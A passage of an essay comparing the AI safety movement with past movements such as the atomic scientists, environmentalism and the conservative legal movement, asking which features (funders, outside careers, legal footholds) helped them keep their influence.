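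Muehlhauser was very unsure whether bad relations with other scientists had mattered. Both fields may have stayed small because their central claims are doubtful. Richard Smalley, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, argued that assemblers of the kind Drexler described could not work. The two cases therefore can't show whether bad relations with other scientists would hold back a sound idea.

The early members of the AI safety movement, a third case, also wrote for the public before they had many technical results and had little patience with academia. Yet the big machine-learning conferences now accept hundreds of safety papers a year. The most obvious difference is that powerful AI, unlike assemblers, has been built.

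The movement could still lose control of the term "AI safety," as Drexler lost control of "nanotechnology." Most people now publishing on safety already have no visible tie to the movement. If governments start to spend billions of dollars on "AI safety," most of the money could go to making chatbots reliable and polite.

### The atomic scientists

The physicists who built the atomic bomb are a common model for AI researchers who fear the results of their own work. Many of them began to organize in the fall of 1945 and soon formed the Federation of American Scientists, which had about 3,000 members at its height. They helped defeat a bill that they thought would leave atomic energy in military hands, and the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control to a civilian commission instead.

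The atomic scientists' movement failed in its larger aim of putting atomic weapons under international control. Talks at the United Nations had deadlocked by the end of 1946, many members went back to their research, and loyalty investigations made dissent risky. In 1949 a committee of government advisers led by J. Robert Oppenheimer opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. President Truman ordered the work to continue, and in 1954 Oppenheimer lost his security clearance.

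The movement was closer to abeyance than to its end that year, though an observer could reasonably have thought it was finished. Twenty-two scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in 1957 in Pugwash, a village in Nova Scotia, as guests of the industrialist Cyrus Eaton. The Pugwash conferences let Soviet and Western experts talk privately for decades. Later in 1957, after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, President Eisenhower brought a science advisory committee into the White House. Scientists from these circles worked on the ideas behind the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere and the 1972 treaty limiting missile defenses.

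Small groups are better placed than mass movements to wait for such openings. Meyer (1993), in *Peace Protest and Policy*, observes that small groups of activists protested against American nuclear policy from the start, while public participation rose and fell enormously. A partial victory can also shrink a mass movement. According to the International Disarmament Institute's *Nuclear Freeze Campaign, 1970s-1980s*, the campaign against testing lost momentum because of the 1963 treaty and then the Vietnam War. The scientists continued to meet as the superpowers moved their tests underground and built more weapons.

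Historians disagree about how much the scientists achieved. Matthew Evangelista argues in *Unarmed Forces* (1999) that their contacts across the Cold War helped to change Soviet policy on nuclear testing and missile defense. Paul Rubinson's *Redefining Science* (2016) is more pessimistic, arguing that the American government withstood the scientists' campaigns and that many of them came to leave out moral arguments and make only technical ones. If both are right, the scientists kept their access partly by not saying some of what they had wanted to say.

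Access could also disappear. President Nixon abolished the White House committee in 1973, after some members publicly opposed projects he supported. Most of them had university jobs to go back to, even if the government paid for some of their research. A safety researcher at a frontier lab has less to fall back on, since leaving usually means losing access to the models as well as the salary.

### American environmentalism

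Environmentalists turned a burst of public concern into laws that outlasted it. Muehlhauser cites Gallup polls in which the share of people who chose air and water pollution as a national problem deserving more government attention rose from 17% in 1965 to 53% in 1970. In April 1970, about 20 million people, roughly a tenth of the country, took part in the first Earth Day at around 12,000 local events. The Environmental Protection Agency opened that year, and over the next six years Congress passed major laws on water pollution, endangered species and toxic chemicals.

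The environmental movement's organizations kept growing after the excitement of 1970. The movement had two full-time lobbyists in Washington in 1969, 40 by 1975 and 88 in 1985. The Sierra Club grew from 16,500 members in 1960 to 246,000 in 1985. Members' dues gave such groups an income that no single donor could take away.

The big environmental groups had almost no part in passing one of the environmental movement's most useful laws, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). Senator Henry Jackson developed the act, which Congress passed in 1969. Its vague requirement that federal agencies study the environmental effects of major projects nearly dropped out of the final bill. The groups at first saw little significance in the law, but they later realized that they could sue an agency that skipped a study or did it badly. Judges read the requirement broadly, and such lawsuits became one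 of the movement's main tactics.

Muehlhauser therefore regards much of environmentalism's success as organic or even accidental. The political scientist Christopher Bosso gives foundations more credit because he found that they supplied early money to almost every environmental organization created in the 1960s and early 1970s. The two accounts are fairly compatible. Foundations helped to start the national groups, but they had little to do with the thousands of local Earth Day events, and small donors later provided most of the largest groups' support.

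AI safety's legal gains are much harder for campaigners to use than environmental law is. Under California's SB 53, only the state attorney general can seek penalties from a lab that breaks its safety promises. Whistleblowers can sue over retaliation, but a campaign group can't sue a lab it thinks has ignored its own safety plan. Environmentalists had been suing under NEPA for more than half a century by May 2025, when the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies' environmental studies, which will make those lawsuits harder to win.

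### The conservative legal movement

The conservative legal movement began partly in response to lawsuits by environmentalists and other liberal groups. The standard history is Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement* (2008), which Muehlhauser thought might be the most impressive of the more than 50 histories he read or skimmed. Teles writes that the movement started badly in the 1970s, when conservatives set up regional law firms that relied on local businessmen. These businessmen abandoned their free-market principles whenever government intervention helped their companies. The firms mostly reacted to liberal lawsuits and had few goals of their own.

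In 1980 Michael Horowitz wrote a report for the Scaife Foundation that criticized nearly all of this work. He advised the movement to become less dependent on business, compete for the best law students, and accept that results might take decades. Several conservative foundations changed their grants accordingly. Law students started the Federalist Society, whose debates attracted young conservatives and introduced them to future colleagues and employers. New public-interest firms chose cases on principle and won several at the Supreme Court, a much better record than any of the earlier firms had.

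The movement's other early success was law and economics, the study of legal rules by their economic effects. Henry Manne, a law professor, ran seminars that taught economics to federal judges, 40% of whom had attended by 1990. The John M. Olin Foundation then helped establish programs at elite law schools. Olin and other conservative foundations gave the field at least $4.45 million between 1985 and 1989. Even adjusted for inflation, that is a small fraction of what Coefficient's technical AI safety team now gives in a year.

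Elliott Ash, Daniel Chen and Suresh Naidu later compared judges' decisions before and after the seminars and found that those who attended used more economic language and ruled against regulators more often. This is stronger evidence of influence than attendance alone, which could mean only that judges enjoyed a free trip.

The conservative legal movement's influence has probably been greatest in the past few years, so nobody can yet know how it will fare two decades after its peak. The Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022, and in 2024 it ended the rule that judges should generally accept an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. In 2025 Trump attacked the Federalist Society over the judges it had recommended. The society could lose its influence over appointments, but the federal judges already appointed on its recommendation can serve for life.

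Teles attributes the movement's influence to patience, honest self-criticism and personal networks. Another explanation is that its ideas often served wealthy people. Muehlhauser considers this perhaps the biggest reason for the rise of neoliberalism, the movement for free markets and limited government that shares its origins with law and economics. Neoliberals cultivated scholars for decades and had an alternative ready when economic policy ran into trouble in the 1970s, but big business also had good reason to fund them. AI safety's demands would cost some of the world's richest companies money, so the same patience might achieve less.

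The AI safety movement could copy Horowitz's report more easily than the earlier movement's luck with donors. AI safety funders could pay a skeptic to write a similar report, starting with the movement's dependence on Anthropic for money and jobs.

### What separates the two groups

The table below compares the movements on five features that might have helped them keep their influence. Careers count only if people could pursue them without depending on the industry or agency the movement wanted to change.

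| Movement | Funders | Independent income | Legal footholds | Outside careers | Test outsiders could apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear freeze (lost) | Many, mostly small | Some donations | None that bound anyone | Few | A signed treaty |
| Population control (lost) | A few foundations, then governments | Little | Government programs | Many | Birth rates |
| Molecular nanotechnology (lost) | Few | Little | None | Very few | A working assembler |
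| Atomic scientists (kept) | Few | Members' university salaries | Civilian control, later treaties | Many | Treaties and weapons counts |
| Environmentalism (kept) | Very many | Members' dues | Agencies, laws and lawsuits | Many | Pollution levels |
| Conservative legal movement (kept) | A few foundations, some companies | Little at first | Court rulings and sympathetic judges | Many | Cases won |

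A movement can apparently keep its influence with only a few donors if they are patient and stay. The conservative legal movement relied on a few foundations and prospered, while the freeze faded despite having many supporters, so the number of funders does not separate the movements that lasted from those that faded. Muehlhauser's cases of bioethics and geriatrics, the medical care of old people, also support this. A few foundations, along with some public money, supported the early growth of bioethics, and Muehlhauser estimates that $10 million to $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s played a major role in transforming medical ethics. The John A. Hartford Foundation had given $451 million to American geriatrics by 2012. Relying on a few donors still leaves a movement exposed if they leave, as AI safety was when FTX collapsed, and a donor who stays can steer it, as foundations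 did with civil rights groups.

A clear test of success doesn't explain which movements kept their influence either, because every movement in the table had one. Drexler's test, though, could show success only at the very end. In population control, counting sterilizations made matters worse, because Indian officials competed to sterilize as many people as possible. AI safety has no comparable measure, so officials and donors may judge it by things they can count, such as published papers or completed audits.

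The availability of careers outside the movement comes closer to distinguishing the movements that kept their influence from those that lost it. All three that kept it could offer such careers, and two of those that lost it could offer few. Population control is the exception, because it lost its influence even though its demographers and clinic staff had plenty of work after 1994. They still used their expertise, but in a field with different aims.

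Legal means of influence best distinguish the movements that kept their influence from those that lost it, especially if we count only the means that supporters could use without a government's permission. Environmentalists could sue under NEPA, and conservative lawyers could bring cases before judges whom no president could dismiss. Population controllers had large official programs, but governments could redirect or end them. The atomic scientists fit this pattern least well, because they could not enforce the treaties they had worked for, such as the missile defense treaty, from which the United States withdrew in 2002.

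The history of bioethics also suggests that timing matters. When American courts and government commissions needed advice on medical ethics in the 1970s and 1980s, bioethicists had already worked on the questions and doctors' organizations mostly had not. The bioethicists shaped early laws and rulings that still have an outsized effect. Muehlhauser quotes the historian Robert Baker's explanation that American medicine had abandoned the subject, whereas doctors' organizations in Europe kept control of it. AI companies have not left a similar gap, since they employ their own safety experts and draft their own bills.

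### How much six cases can prove

Even the pattern in legal footholds could easily be a coincidence. Suppose each of the five features were decided by a coin toss, regardless of a movement's fate. Any one feature would have a 1 in 64 chance of appearing in all three movements that kept their influence and in none of the others. The chance that at least one of the five would do so is about 8%. With three reasonable, independent ways to define each feature, it would rise to about 21%. Someone who already knows the outcomes can often find a definition that fits them, such as the one that excludes programs supporters can't enforce.

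Which movements kept their influence is open to dispute. Cortright's account could justify including the nuclear freeze movement, because its activists went on to win votes against the MX missile and nuclear testing. Rubinson's account might justify excluding the atomic scientists. After either change, legal footholds would no longer separate the movements that kept their influence from those that didn't.

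The choice of cases also favors movements that survived. Muehlhauser chose his partly because he could find useful histories of them, and successful movements are more likely to have archives, loyal alumni and donors who pay for books. There must have been many small groups with patient donors and good legal ideas that are now forgotten. Gamson's sample of American groups had a milder form of this problem. Muehlhauser investigated bioethics fairly thoroughly, but he wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, and he warned that his impressions of the fields other than bioethics were even more likely to be wrong.

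Even when the history is well documented, it's hard to know what a movement caused. Giugni gives the example of Shell, which in 1995 dropped its plan to sink an old oil platform, the Brent Spar, after Greenpeace called for a boycott and sales fell. He points out that even in this fairly simple case, someone else, such as a politician, could have changed the company's mind. It's much harder to tell how much a movement contributed to environmental law, because several rich countries passed pollution laws around 1970.

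Two of the movements that lost influence still got much of what they wanted. The freeze campaign faded, but the world's stock of nuclear warheads fell from about 70,000 in 1986 to around 12,000 today. The population control movement also lost influence, but the average number of births per woman worldwide has fallen from about five in the 1960s to a little over two, a decline Connelly credits more to women's emancipation than to population control.

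Some movements kept their influence while the problems they worked on grew. Emissions of the six most common air pollutants in the United States fell by 78% between 1970 and 2020, but the world now emits about two and a half times as much carbon dioxide as it did in 1970. The number of nuclear warheads rose more than tenfold between the first Pugwash conference and 1986. Arms controllers and environmentalists could keep working after such failures and recover some of the losses later. If AI safety researchers are right that people could permanently lose control of AI, their movement might not be able to recover from such a failure.
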